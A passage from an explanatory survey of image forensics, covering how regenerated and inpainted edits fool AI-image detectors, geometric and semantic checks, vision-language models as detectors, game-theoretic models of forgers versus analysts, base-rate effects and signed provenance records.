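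Pandey's own detector uses the fact that a second round trip changes a picture less than the first. Rounding works in a similar way. Rounding 37 to the nearest ten moves it by 3, but rounding the resulting 40 again moves it by nothing. The detector makes an autoencoder copy $R(v)$ of the questioned picture $v$ and compares the two with the vision network $\phi$:

$$s(v) = -\log\big(1 - \cos(\phi(v), \phi(R(v)))\big).$$

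The cosine is 1 if the network's descriptions of the two pictures point in the same direction. A cosine of 0.99 gives a score of 4.6, and one of 0.999 gives 6.9. A high score suggests that the picture had already been through the autoencoder.

This method caught 94–100% of the pictures from four Stable Diffusion versions at a 5% false positive rate when it used the generator's exact decoder, but only 7–42% when it used a nearly identical version. Analysts can download the decoders of open models, but not those of closed commercial editors. The score also cannot separate a generated picture from a laundered photograph if both came out of the same decoder. Pandey trained versions of the detector on photographs and their copies. Resizing an image once and then saving it as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered the detection rate of these versions by 19 to 27 percentage points.

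### Laundering by accident

Many people regenerate pictures without meaning to deceive. Generative super-resolution, which photo apps offer as enhancement, enlarges a picture and invents plausible fine detail. In TGIF2, Mareen and colleagues applied Real-ESRGAN, a popular open super-resolution program, to spliced edits, then shrank the pictures back to their original size. For comparison, they enlarged and shrank the same edits by ordinary interpolation. The two treatments changed the pixel values by similar amounts overall. These are the F1 scores for fourfold enlargement.

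| Localiser | Before | Ordinary interpolation | Real-ESRGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| TruFor | 0.78 | about 0.7 | 0.22 |
| MMFusion | 0.69 | 0.64 | about 0.2 |

Ordinary interpolation blurs the traces of manipulation, but Real-ESRGAN replaces the fine detail that contains them. Someone who sharpens a doctored picture with it before forwarding the picture can erase the evidence of another person's forgery. Mareen and colleagues point out that neural image compression harms localisers in a similar way.

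Mareen and colleagues also tested synthetic image detectors on regenerated edits, where the same treatment had mixed effects. PatchCraft's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.48, no better than guessing, while B-Free's fell only from 0.92 to 0.84. A version of SPAI trained on pictures from the web improved from 0.65 to 0.83. Real-ESRGAN is itself a generative network, so a detector may respond to its traces after those of the editing tool are gone.

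## Why detectors respond to processing rather than meaning

Forensic tools detect traces of operations on pixel values, and sharpening a holiday picture in a photo app can leave the same traces as adding a stranger to it. A judge or news editor wants to know whether the picture, or a claim about what it shows, is deceptive. A detector can therefore flag an honest picture or miss a deceptive one, such as an unedited photo with a false caption.

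Böhme and Kirchner express the difference in a definition. Two images $I$ and $J$ are semantically equivalent if, for some scene $N$,

$$|\mathrm{dist}(I, N) - \mathrm{dist}(J, N)| < d.$$

Here $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how far an image departs from the scene in meaning, and $d$ is a tolerance that depends on how much of the scene the lower-quality image still shows. $N$ must be the scene the camera recorded. If $N$ could be any scene, photographs of a cat and a dog would count as equivalent, because both are equally far in meaning from an erupting volcano. A processed copy of an authentic photograph stays authentic as long as it is semantically equivalent to the original with respect to the recorded scene.

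Suppose a photograph of two ministers shaking hands has a distance of 0.02 from the event, and the threshold for authenticity, $d$, is 0.1. A thumbnail at 0.05 is still authentic. A version with a third minister painted in might be at 0.6, which makes it a counterfeit even if 95% of its pixels are unchanged. Nobody has a formula for this distance, $\mathrm{dist}$, and Böhme and Kirchner assume that semantic equivalence is measurable. They concede that authenticity is often too hard to prove, so investigators work out how an image was produced and combine that with other evidence.

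Passing a real photograph through a generator's autoencoder, with no other change, produces a copy that shows the same scene and is authentic by this definition. The laundering tests showed that many detectors still flag such copies. Conversely, Fridrich's stain, recoloured to look like blood, keeps the camera's sensor pattern and passes a PRNU test. A photograph of last year's flood posted as today's is a clearer case, because it contains no false pixels for a test to detect.

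### The Inpainting Exchange experiment

Trace-based detectors could still be useful if they responded mainly to the false part of a picture. To test whether they do, Nebioglu and colleagues took fully regenerated edits and copied the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region, an operation they call Inpainting Exchange. The resulting spliced edit keeps exactly the same generated content inside the edited region, so a detector that responds to this content should give both versions nearly the same score.

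The 30,000 photographs came from four datasets: 2,903 celebrity portraits, 12,041 street scenes, 7,944 indoor scenes and 7,112 varied web pictures. Each photograph appears in a real, a regenerated and an exchanged version, for a total of 90,000 images. Kandinsky 2.2, OpenJourney and Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the edits. About half of the edited regions cover at most 5% of the picture. All versions went through the same JPEG save, so a detector could not tell them apart by file format.

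The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of real and edited pictures, so guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the share of exchanged edits that each detector caught.

| Detector | Regenerated edits | Exchanged edits | Exchanged edits caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 12.0% |
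| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% | 38.1% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 64.9% |

Corvi2023 is a network trained on the output of latent diffusion models. Hive Moderation and Sightengine are commercial services, and Nebioglu and colleagues tested each on 1,000 images. The other four are research detectors.

Nearly all the new errors were missed edits. When Corvi2023 raised an alarm on the exchanged set, it was right 96% of the time, so a user who checks only the alarms would not notice that it misses almost nine edits in ten. UnivFD kept its score because that score was already poor. Across all 16 systems, those that did best on regenerated edits lost the most (a rank correlation of 0.95), partly because a detector that starts at 55% could not fall much further.

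Ordinary damage to the picture had a much smaller effect. After a JPEG save at quality 80, Hive Moderation still scored 88.5% and Sightengine 83.1%.

### What the controls rule out

The exchange may confuse detectors by creating an unnatural hybrid, or detectors may respond to the seam between the old and new pixels. To distinguish these explanations, Nebioglu and colleagues varied the generated content, the background and the seam one at a time and recorded how often Corvi2023 flagged the result.

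| Picture | Generated content | Decoded background | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | no | no | 1% |
| Photograph after an autoencoder round trip | no | yes | 91% |
| Regenerated edit with the real object put back | no | yes | 88% |
| Regenerated edit | yes | yes | 89% |
| Exchanged edit | yes | no | 11% |
| RePaint edit | yes | no | 10% |

Restoring the background changed the detection rate by 78 points, while replacing every generated pixel with a real one changed it by one. Corvi2023 missed RePaint's edits just as often, although RePaint leaves no seam between decoded and original material. Accuracy stayed between 53% and 62% across seven ways of blending the border. The autoencoder round trip causes nearly all of the change in the background, so detectors also flag a photograph with no false content after it passes through the autoencoder.

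Corvi2023 can respond to generated content when given only the edited region, and was then about 75% accurate on both regenerated and exchanged edits. Given only the background, it scored 94.9% on regenerated edits and 56.1% on exchanged ones, almost the same as on whole pictures. In a whole picture, then, the background outweighs the evidence in the edited region.

Nebioglu and colleagues also explain the drop mathematically. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two kinds of image have identical statistics and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The divergence between real and edited pictures splits into two terms:

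$$D(P_{\text{real}} \,\|\, P_{\text{edited}}) = D_{\text{background}} + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{region} \mid \text{background}}\big].$$

Restoring the original background makes the background term exactly zero. It can also increase the other term, which measures how unusual the edited region is given its surroundings, because a generated patch without sensor noise now sits among pixels that have it. The proof therefore assumes that the background term falls by more than the other term rises. In the experiments, this assumption held for edits covering up to about 80% of the picture.

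Localisers such as TruFor measure the remaining term, which is why they did well on the spliced edits in the previous section and badly on the regenerated ones.

Nebioglu and colleagues also asked 153 people from ten countries to judge 20 pictures each as real or AI-edited. The participants recognised 63.8% of the regenerated edits and 56.2% of the exchanged ones, and correctly accepted 71.6% of the real photographs. Much of the drop between regenerated and exchanged edits came from faces. It was 15.5 points on celebrity portraits edited somewhere other than the face, apparently because the decoder slightly distorts faces that it redraws, and 0.6 points on indoor scenes.

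People caught 56.2% of the edits, while the commercial services' 55% is their accuracy over real and edited pictures, so Nebioglu and colleagues compare different measures when they conclude that people and machines fail together at around 55%. Measured by accuracy, people scored 67.7% on regenerated edits and 63.9% on exchanged ones, a drop of about 4 points, compared with 37 for the services. Human judgement is therefore weak here but depends much less on the background.

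### Shortcuts in the training pictures

Networks often score well by using a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in their training data, which is called shortcut learning. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) describes several shortcuts in forensic datasets. In 2013 researchers noticed that the forged and untouched pictures in one collection had different JPEG qualities, so a classifier could learn the quality setting instead of the forgery. Collections of generated images often contain lossless PNG files next to JPEG photographs. In another collection, all the real pictures had been resized to one resolution, but the generated ones had not.

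Detectors can also use subject matter as a shortcut. For images from the same generator, the scores of a detector called RINE shifted between "real" and "fake" depending on which photo collection had supplied the subjects. Another detector, NPR, was 87% accurate on one test collection and 51% on another.

Guillaro and colleagues designed B-Free to remove these differences. They started from 51,517 photographs and used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make six artificial versions of each. In some, the generator redrew the photograph with its content unchanged, and in others it replaced an object. They restored the original background in half of the versions so that B-Free also learned from spliced edits.

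Matching the content made detection much more accurate. The same network averaged 61.9% accuracy across ten test sources when trained on pictures generated from captions, and 81.4% when trained on redrawn versions of the real photographs. Adding the object replacements and stronger distortions raised this to 96.4%. On about 1,400 real and fake pictures that had gone viral, B-Free stayed at around 92% many days after the first post, while most rivals were below 70%. Guillaro and colleagues expect the method to fail on a future generator that works in a completely different way.

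Each generated image in B-Free's training set shows nearly the same thing as its original, so the detector cannot learn to rely on subject matter. It is meant to respond only to the generator's traces.

### What B-Free reads from an edit

B-Free is the best counterexample to the claim that detectors ignore generated content, because it scored 81.1% on exchanged edits. Nebioglu and colleagues reply that, despite this overall score, it fails on small edits. It caught 56% of edits covering at most a fifth of the picture, which they describe as a collapse towards chance. These small edits make up 76% of the test set.

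Comparing 81.1% with 56% overstates the difference, because the first is accuracy over real and edited pictures and the second is only the share of edits caught. B-Free accepts about 98% of real photographs, so its accuracy on small edits is about 77%. A detector that guessed would flag real pictures as often as edited ones.

The comparison by size is stronger evidence. The table gives the share of edits that B-Free caught.

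| Share of the picture edited | Regenerated | Exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| up to 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| over 40% | 100% | 99% |

The generated pixels are identical in both columns, so the background accounts for 44 points in the smallest group. B-Free evidently uses both the background and the generated content. For B-Free and another detector, SPAI, the background had about twice as much influence as the generated content, compared with 36 to 78 times for Corvi2023, DDA and the two commercial services. Small edits often matter most in practice. For example, removing a weapon from someone's hand may change only 2% of a picture.

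Further training on exchanged edits helped B-Free a little. It then caught 65% of the small ones, and its accuracy on exchanged edits from FLUX.1, which it had not seen, rose from 55% to 61%. Training it on ordinary regenerated edits reduced its accuracy on exchanged edits from 81% to 63%. The background signal is easier to learn, so a network that can use it comes to rely on it. More data did not solve the problem either, as ten times as many pictures added only 7.5 points in tests with another network.

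Even a detector that relied entirely on the edited region would be responding to how that region was produced. If a restorer filled a scratch in a portrait with the same generator a forger used to swap a face, the detector should flag both edits.

### Shadows, mirrors and vanishing points

Some methods examine the scene instead of the pixel statistics. Parallel edges in the scene, such as those along rows of windows on a building, must meet at a single vanishing point when extended in a photograph. Suppose three such edges lie on the lines $y = 0.5x + 100$, $y = 0.2x + 220$ and $y = -0.1x + 340$, which all pass through the point (400, 300). If the third edge belonged to a pasted balcony and lay on $y = -0.1x + 360$, it would miss that point by 20 pixels.

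Shadows and mirrors allow similar tests. A line from a point on a shadow through the part of the object that cast it leads to the light source, so with a single light, all such lines in the picture must meet at one point. Lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror must too. Resizing and recompression hardly move these points, so the tests can work on copies that have lost every faint trace. They need a scene with suitable geometry and someone to mark the points correctly.

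Farid applied tests of this kind to the generator DALL·E 2 in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022). Buildings and shadows were mostly consistent within a small area but not across the whole picture, and reflections were often implausible. He added that it might be only a matter of time before generators learned full consistency.

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, automated the idea. They selected pictures that were hard for a pixel-based classifier and gave three new classifiers only geometric information. One received the outlines of objects and their shadows, one the straight lines, and one a map of the perspective. The new classifiers reached AUCs between 0.72 and 0.97 on images from 2023 generators.

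What these classifiers learned is less clear. They learned from collections of real and generated pictures, so they could have picked up differences in composition, such as how often furniture appears in a room, as well as errors of projection. Highlighted regions in some examples did coincide with geometric errors, but differences in composition could still explain the rest.

Generated pictures still contain geometric errors. *ControlVP* (2025) presents a user-guided tool that corrects inconsistent vanishing points. *Fill My Mirror* (2026) describes physically consistent reflections as an unsolved challenge and uses the geometry of the visible scene to fill mirrors more accurately. Analysts can therefore still learn something from perspective and reflections, but forgers can use the methods in both papers to repair such errors.

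Image generators now handle shadows better. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) removed an object's shadow from real photographs and had FLUX.1 Kontext, an open editing model, redraw it. The model got the direction right in 85.9% of scenes. A correct shadow is therefore weak evidence that the object was there, though one in the wrong direction is still a reason for suspicion.

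A manipulated image can be physically consistent and still deceive. If a forger removes a person together with the person's shadow, the lines joining the remaining objects to their shadows will still converge correctly.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take in pictures and answer in words, so they might judge what a picture means. *GenShield* (2026) gives its model a checklist that includes the number of fingers, the vanishing points of buildings, the direction and softness of shadows, and whether mirrors match the room. Under the instructions in *MIRAGE* (2025), professional retouching and background changes count as real if the result looks natural and believable, so a convincing picture that moves a politician from an office to a prison cell would pass. Both sets of instructions test whether a scene is plausible, and a competent forgery usually is.

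Morita and colleagues tested how well such models check shadows. They made pairs of pictures from 458 real scenes. One picture in each pair had the correct shadow, and in the other they had mirrored the object and its shadow but not the background. They asked each model which picture was physically correct.

| | Reads whether a visible shadow points left or right | Picks the picture with the correct shadow |
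|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.1% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 63.0% |
| People | 97.6% | 90.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

These models can describe a shadow but mostly could not tell whether it belonged in the scene. Prompting 19 open models to reason step by step did not help. When each model instead asked an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, to draw the missing shadow and then chose the picture that matched, average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 73.5%. The open model Gemma-4-31B improved from 50.3% to 89.6%. Generators apparently learn where shadows fall because they have to draw them, so the tools forgers use may also be good for detecting forgeries.

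Training a model on physical errors does not guarantee that it learns physics. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) rendered 5,500 pictures with ten kinds of physical violation, such as missing reflections and floating objects, and trained LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, to name the violation. Its F1 averaged 64.0% across the categories on new scenes, but 40.8% when the researchers produced the same violations by a different method, for example by moving the light instead of pasting in a shadow from another rendering. The model had therefore partly learned to recognize traces of how the examples were made.

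The strongest models do much better at a different task, telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models 198 portraits, which were either real photographs or versions of the same people made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. GPT-5.6 Sol was 92.8% accurate, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties. The best models of the previous month had reached 87.1%, so results even a few months old can understate what current models can do. Claude Fable 5 caught every generated portrait but also flagged 22.7% of the real ones.

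This task can be done without judging meaning. The real and generated portraits showed the same people, and the models' stated reasons were mostly smooth skin, texture and a too-perfect look, which concern how a picture was rendered.

The models' explanations are also unreliable as evidence. When a model cited over-smooth skin, its accuracy was 24 points above average on generated portraits and 78 points below average on real photographs. Models that had decided on "AI" tended to mention smooth skin whether or not they were right. Citing it was still somewhat informative, since "AI" verdicts that did so were 12 points more accurate. *Beyond Generation* (2026) reviews studies in which models described distortions that were not in the picture.

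*EviDet* (2026) presents a way to check a detector's explanation of its verdict. The detector marks the regions that supposedly justify the verdict, and training compares its verdicts when only those regions remain and when they are removed. If the verdict stays the same without them, the explanation is wrong.

Inpainting Exchange applies a similar check to detectors that supposedly use meaning. Nebioglu and colleagues classify C2P-CLIP as a semantic detector, and it builds on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Its accuracy fell from 69.6% to 56.2% when only the background pixels changed and the scene stayed the same. It also flagged 68% of unedited photographs that had been through the autoencoder. A network that can recognise objects does not necessarily use that ability to judge whether a picture is genuine.

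The localiser by Liang and Sheng also combines CLIP with frequency traces. It starts from the phrases "an authentic image region" and "a manipulated image region" and learns which image patches match each phrase. A well-made fake cat looks the same as a real one, so the localiser has to learn the difference from its training data. Prominent untouched objects can trigger strong responses, similar to the object bias that TGIF2 exposed in other localisers, so Liang and Sheng added a filter based on frequency traces.

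### Comparing a picture with what else is known

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, has funded work on content-based checks. Its Media Forensics programme distinguished between digital integrity (pixels), physical integrity (light and perspective) and semantic integrity (whether a picture agrees with other information about the event). A successor programme, Semantic Forensics, began around 2020 and concentrated on errors of meaning, including mismatches between the text, pictures and sound of a news item. Its aims included detecting false media, tracing their source and judging whether their makers had malicious intent.

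DARPA's standard example of a semantic error is a generated face with mismatched earrings. Looking for mismatches tests plausibility, and it stops working when generators learn to draw matching pairs. It can also wrongly flag real photographs, because some people wear odd earrings on purpose. DARPA's Semantic Forensics program entered its final phase in 2024, before instruction-based editors became common, so its results are a poor guide to how well such checks work on current edits.

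Outside information can be used to check the scene $N$ in Böhme and Kirchner's definition directly. If a photograph is captioned as showing Berlin at solar noon on 21 June, the sun should be about 61 degrees above the horizon, and a two-metre post on level ground should cast a shadow of about 1.1 metres. If the shadow in the picture is four metres long, the caption is false, whether or not anyone has edited the image. An older copy of the flood photograph on a news website would likewise show that the claimed date is false.

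Recompression does not affect this kind of check, and a forger cannot defeat it by cleaning up pixel statistics. But the check needs a claim to test, so a picture without a date, a place or a caption gives the examiner nothing to compare it with. A forger who changes one face in an otherwise accurate scene may also leave every checkable fact intact.

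## Why forgers can answer each new detector, and what limits them

Forgers found ways around the first tests for resizing, JPEG compression and sensor fingerprints, and analysts then found ways to detect the concealment. The forgers could respond each time because the detector measured very little of the picture.

### The better image model

Every detector relies on an image model, a simplified description of what genuine pictures are like. The detector reduces millions of pixel values to a few statistics, often to a single number, and compares them with what the model predicts. A forger only has to get those statistics right. For example, shuffling a photograph's pixels into random order turns it into static but doesn't change how often each of the 256 grey levels occurs, so a detector that checks only those counts could not detect the change.

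The analyst can respond by measuring something else, such as pairs of neighbouring pixels, and the forger then has to imitate the pairs. Böhme and Kirchner call this a "competition for the best image model". A model with more dimensions makes the forger's work harder, but the analyst needs more examples to learn what is normal, and unaltered images can look abnormal in more ways. They recommend models with several dimensions but not many, and machine learning where the number becomes unmanageable. In 2012 they found it somewhat reassuring that nobody had published an attack on a forensic detector built by machine learning. Such attacks have since appeared in the form of adversarial perturbations, where a forger who has the detector's neural network can calculate which pixels to change without any image model.

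A targeted attack exploits the weaknesses of one detector, while a universal attack tries to preserve so many statistics that the forgery also passes tests the forger has never seen. Böhme and Kirchner consider universal attacks much harder. Applying all the known targeted attacks in turn does not generally produce a universal one, because the attacks interfere with each other. Böhme and Kirchner give an example from steganography, the hiding of messages in images. One method smoothed away the faint block edges that its message left in a JPEG image. This fooled the measure of block edges its developer had tuned it for, but researchers who measured the edges differently detected it easily. Barni and colleagues use "universal" more narrowly, for an attack that works on every detector using a particular kind of measurement. Such attacks exist for detectors that count single pixel values or single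 JPEG coefficients.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. After editing, a forger can hide traces in the finished picture, for example by adding noise to conceal JPEG compression. During editing, a forger can use a method that doesn't leave the usual trace, such as resizing a picture with irregular sampling. Attacks during editing require closer knowledge of how the image was made. They can even happen inside the camera. Böhme and Kirchner mention the Canon Hack Development Kit, free software that lets owners run almost any processing on many Canon cameras, so an image can leave the camera without telltale traces.

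### A ceiling on every detector

Some forgeries would escape even the best possible detector. Let $P(I)$ be the probability that a genuine picture is exactly $I$, and $Q(I)$ the probability that a forged one is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

$$D = \sum_I P(I)\,\ln\frac{P(I)}{Q(I)}.$$

Any detector amounts to a set $A$ of pictures that it flags, so its false positive rate is $P(A)$ and its true positive rate $Q(A)$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the gap between the two:

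$$Q(A) - P(A) \le \sqrt{D/2}.$$

On equal numbers of genuine and forged pictures, accuracy is the average of $Q(A)$ and $1 - P(A)$. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{Q(A) - P(A)}{2} \le \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{D}{8}}.$$

If $D = 0.02$, computed with natural logarithms, no detector can be more than 55% accurate, and one with a 5% false positive rate can catch at most 15% of forgeries.

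A small example comes very close to this ceiling. Suppose the only difference between the two kinds of picture is that a certain peak appears in the spectrum of 50% of genuine pictures and 60% of forged ones. Then

$$D = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.02.$$

A detector does best by flagging every picture with the peak. It then classifies 60% of the forged pictures and 50% of the genuine ones correctly, or 55% overall, and a larger network would do no better.

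Böhme and Kirchner call an attack $\varepsilon$-reliable if the divergence $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and perfectly reliable if $D$ is zero. Reducing a picture to a few statistics can lower $D$ but never raise it, so a forger may bring $D$ to zero for a histogram while it stays large for the whole picture. A better detector can then expose an attack that looked perfect against the old one.

Nobody can compute $D$ for real photographs. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, there are about $10^{2466}$ possible grey pictures. Almost every photograph in a collection of a billion occurs only once, so counting occurrences cannot give its probability. Good forgeries are also hard to sample because, as Böhme and Kirchner pointed out, they take time and depend on the forger's creativity. Researchers can now generate hundreds of thousands of edits, but these come from a few tools and don't reflect the choices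 of people who want to deceive. New phones and apps keep changing what genuine pictures look like.

The bound implies that if a detector is 90% accurate on a balanced test set, $D$ for the two sources behind that set is at least $8 \times 0.4^2 = 1.28$. A detector's failure gives no such estimate, because $D$ may be tiny or the detector may be measuring the wrong thing. For the same reason, a forger whose images pass every known test cannot know whether the next test will find a difference.

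### A game with a limit on changes

Game theory lets researchers work out what both sides would do if each knew the other's options, instead of following the exchange one step at a time. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, analysed a game between a defender and an attacker. A source emits a sequence of symbols, much as a camera emits pixel values. The defender knows how often source $X$ emits each symbol and must decide whether a given sequence came from $X$. The attacker has a sequence from another source, $Y$, and may alter it by an average of at most $L$ per symbol.

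The defender chooses which sequences to accept, with a false positive rate that must shrink exponentially as the sequences get longer. The attacker chooses the alterations. The pay-off is the probability that the defender accepts an altered sequence from $Y$, which the attacker tries to maximize and the defender tries to minimize.

Barni and Tondi restrict the defender to counting symbols. At least for long sequences, the defender's best strategy is then the same whatever the attacker does: accept a sequence if the divergence between its symbol frequencies and those of $X$ is below a threshold. The defender doesn't need to know $Y$ or the attack to apply this rule. The attacker's best reply is to move the frequencies as close to those of $X$ as the limit allows.

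The winner depends on the earth mover's distance between the two sources. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. Barni and Tondi call it the security margin. The defender wins if this distance is greater than $L$, and both error rates then fall towards zero as the sequences get longer. Otherwise the attacker wins.

Doubling the contrast of a dark picture leaves only even grey levels, whereas neighbouring levels are about equally common in comparable genuine pictures. The smallest repair is to move half of the pixels at each level up by one. This changes pixels by half a grey level on average, which is too little to see, and a defender who checks only the histogram will miss the manipulation.

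Barni and Tondi use a simpler case to distinguish security from robustness. Suppose source $X$ emits ones 60% of the time and source $Y$ 50% of the time. An attacker can make a sequence from $Y$ look like one from $X$ by changing only 10% of its symbols, from zeros to ones. If random noise flips 10% of the symbols instead, the share of ones stays at 50% and the defender can still recognise the sequence, so the detector is robust to noise but not secure against an attack of the same size.

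In practice, neither side knows the exact frequencies of $X$, so Barni and Tondi also study a game in which both players learn them from the same sample. This helps the attacker for any fixed limit on false positives, but the security margin stays the same. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) considers an attacker who tampers with the defender's sample, and *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) considers an attacker who can alter sequences from both sources.

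The model treats symbols as independent, but neighbouring pixels in real pictures are strongly related, and a defender who measures those relations can make the forger's task harder. The model also limits the average change, while a real forger mainly needs the picture to show the right thing. Editing tools that redraw the whole image typically change background pixels by six grey levels or more, twelve times the margin in the contrast example, and most viewers don't notice.

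### A game about how much to hide

Stamm, Lin and Liu modelled a game between an investigator and a forger whose concealment leaves traces of its own. The investigator moves first, dividing a fixed allowance of false alarms between two detectors, one for the manipulation and one for the concealment. The forger then chooses the strength of the concealment, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The investigator tries to maximise the probability that at least one detector catches the forgery. The forger tries to minimise that probability plus a penalty for visible damage.

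Stamm tested the model on video. An encoder predicts many frames from earlier ones and stores the prediction error. Deleting frames and saving the video again makes this error rise at regular intervals. A forger can hide this pattern by storing false motion data, which raises the error in the other frames. An investigator can detect this by recalculating the motion and comparing it with the motion stored in the file.

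Without concealment, Stamm's detectors caught at least 90% of the edited videos at a false positive rate below 10%. With concealment, he looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. At a total false positive rate of 8.3%, the investigator should allot all the allowed false positives to the concealment detector, and the forger should conceal at strength 0.4. The investigator then catches 38.9% of the forgeries, fewer than either detector catches alone at that false positive rate. Partial concealment works better for the forger because it weakens the original trace without leaving much of a new one.

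The result depends heavily on how many false alarms the investigator can accept. Detection stayed below 50% at false alarm rates up to about 10%, but reached at least 85% above 15%. But Stamm used only 36 videos, so one false alarm changes the false alarm rate by 2.8 points, and the jump in detection depends on about three videos.

The equilibrium also holds only for the detectors and the attack included in the game. If the investigator discovers a new trace, both sides have to work out new strategies. Game theory can therefore show which side does better in a known game, but it cannot predict who will invent the next test.

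### Does the forger have the advantage?

Forgers can read about detectors and run a picture through them before publishing it. If a forger made ten versions of a picture and each had an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$. Versions of the same forgery share most of their traces, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a detector's catch rate on single attempts overstates how well it works against a forger who keeps trying.

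Forgers can also remove many traces by shrinking and recompressing a picture. This requires no knowledge of the detector and looks innocent, because most people who share pictures do the same. According to Barni and colleagues, such simple processing was very effective even against general manipulation detectors that used large sets of statistics. However, a forger can hardly present a recompressed picture as the camera's original. A court or a magazine can demand the original file, but someone who sees the picture on social media usually cannot.

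Once a forged image is published, the forger can no longer change that file, but analysts can test it with every detector invented later. This matters in a court case that lasts for years, but much less for a false picture meant to influence an election the next day.

The forger also has to pass all the tests at once, including ones the forger doesn't know about. In 2004 Popescu and Farid conjectured that this would become harder as the number of tools grew. Böhme and Kirchner replied that researchers still had to measure how much harder. In Stamm's game the forger faced two tests and still escaped detection 61% of the time at the lower false positive rate, so adding a second test is not always enough to catch the forger.

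Testing for more traces can raise the ceiling that the divergence bound sets on accuracy. The divergences of independent traces add up, so ten such traces with $D = 0.02$ each give a total of 0.2, which raises the ceiling from 55% to 66%. Traces from the same processing step add less, because they mostly repeat the same information.

Detection also depends on how the analyst combines the tests. An analyst who acts on an alarm from any of five independent detectors must set each one's false positive rate to about 1% to keep the overall rate at 5%, and each detector then catches fewer forgeries than it would at 5%. Adding up the strength of the evidence from all five usually works better, but it requires knowing how strongly their errors are related.

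A single leftover trace can expose a forgery, but innocent processing may have left the same trace. The analyst has the greatest advantage when someone has made a specific claim, such as that the file came straight from a certain camera, because one trace inconsistent with the claim refutes it.

### Secret detectors

Developers could keep a detector secret so that forgers can't test their work against it, but Böhme and Kirchner expect the benefit to be temporary and uncertain. If the detector is used in a public court, independent experts must be able to examine it, and it may not stay secret afterward. Böhme and Kirchner cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret.

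A detector that uses a key to choose its measurements at random follows the same principle. An examiner could draw a new key for each case after the forger has published the picture, then disclose the key in court without helping that forger. The random choice may leave out some of the best measurements, which can reduce accuracy.

Keeping a detector secret gives little protection if anyone can query it. According to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, Google reserves a dashboard for detecting SynthID, the invisible watermark it adds to its AI-generated images, for early testers and journalists who verify content. But anyone can upload a picture to Google's Gemini chatbot and ask whether AI made it. People have also published tools that they claim remove the watermark. Closing public access would make such tools harder to test, but it would also stop outsiders from measuring the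 detector's errors.

### Alarms among a million pictures

Even when nobody attacks a detector, most of its alarms can be false if forgeries are rare. Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 1,000 are forged, with a detector that catches 90% of forgeries and has a false positive rate of 5%. It raises 900 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is correct. The table shows how this share changes with the number of forgeries.

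| Forged images in a million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 250,000 | 225,000 | 37,500 | 86% |

The last row is closer to the work of a fact-checker, who mostly sees pictures that somebody already doubts. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity checks. That figure is a rough guide because it isn't limited to images. The same detector can therefore be useful to a fact-checker but harmful as an automatic filter on a platform.

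This detector is 18 times as likely to flag a forged picture as a genuine one, because $0.90/0.05 = 18$. Among the million images, the odds that a picture is forged are 1 to 999 before the test and about 1 to 56 after an alarm. An alarm from a second independent detector with the same error rates would raise the odds to about 1 to 3, and an alarm from a third would raise them to nearly 6 to 1.

Real detectors are rarely independent, because the same innocent processing can mislead several of them. The head of ZeroGPT, a commercial detection service, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that resizing and compression can cause false alarms, as can unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, which are common in news pictures from conflict zones. False alarms are then most common among the pictures that people most want to check, and an average false positive rate measured on everyday photographs would understate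 the rate for those pictures.

### Marks added on purpose

The contest might change if cameras and generators deliberately added evidence, so that analysts did not have to rely on accidental traces. For example, they could attach a signed provenance record. The camera or program computes a short digest of the file, adds information about its origin and editing, and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing even one pixel makes the check fail. Content Credentials work this way. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, they can help show where content came from and whether someone used AI to create or edit it.

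A forger cannot produce a valid signature by imitating image statistics, however good the image model is. Removing the signed record is much easier, since a screenshot does not include it. In 2012, Böhme and Kirchner thought a closed system of trustworthy cameras would be costly and probably politically impossible.

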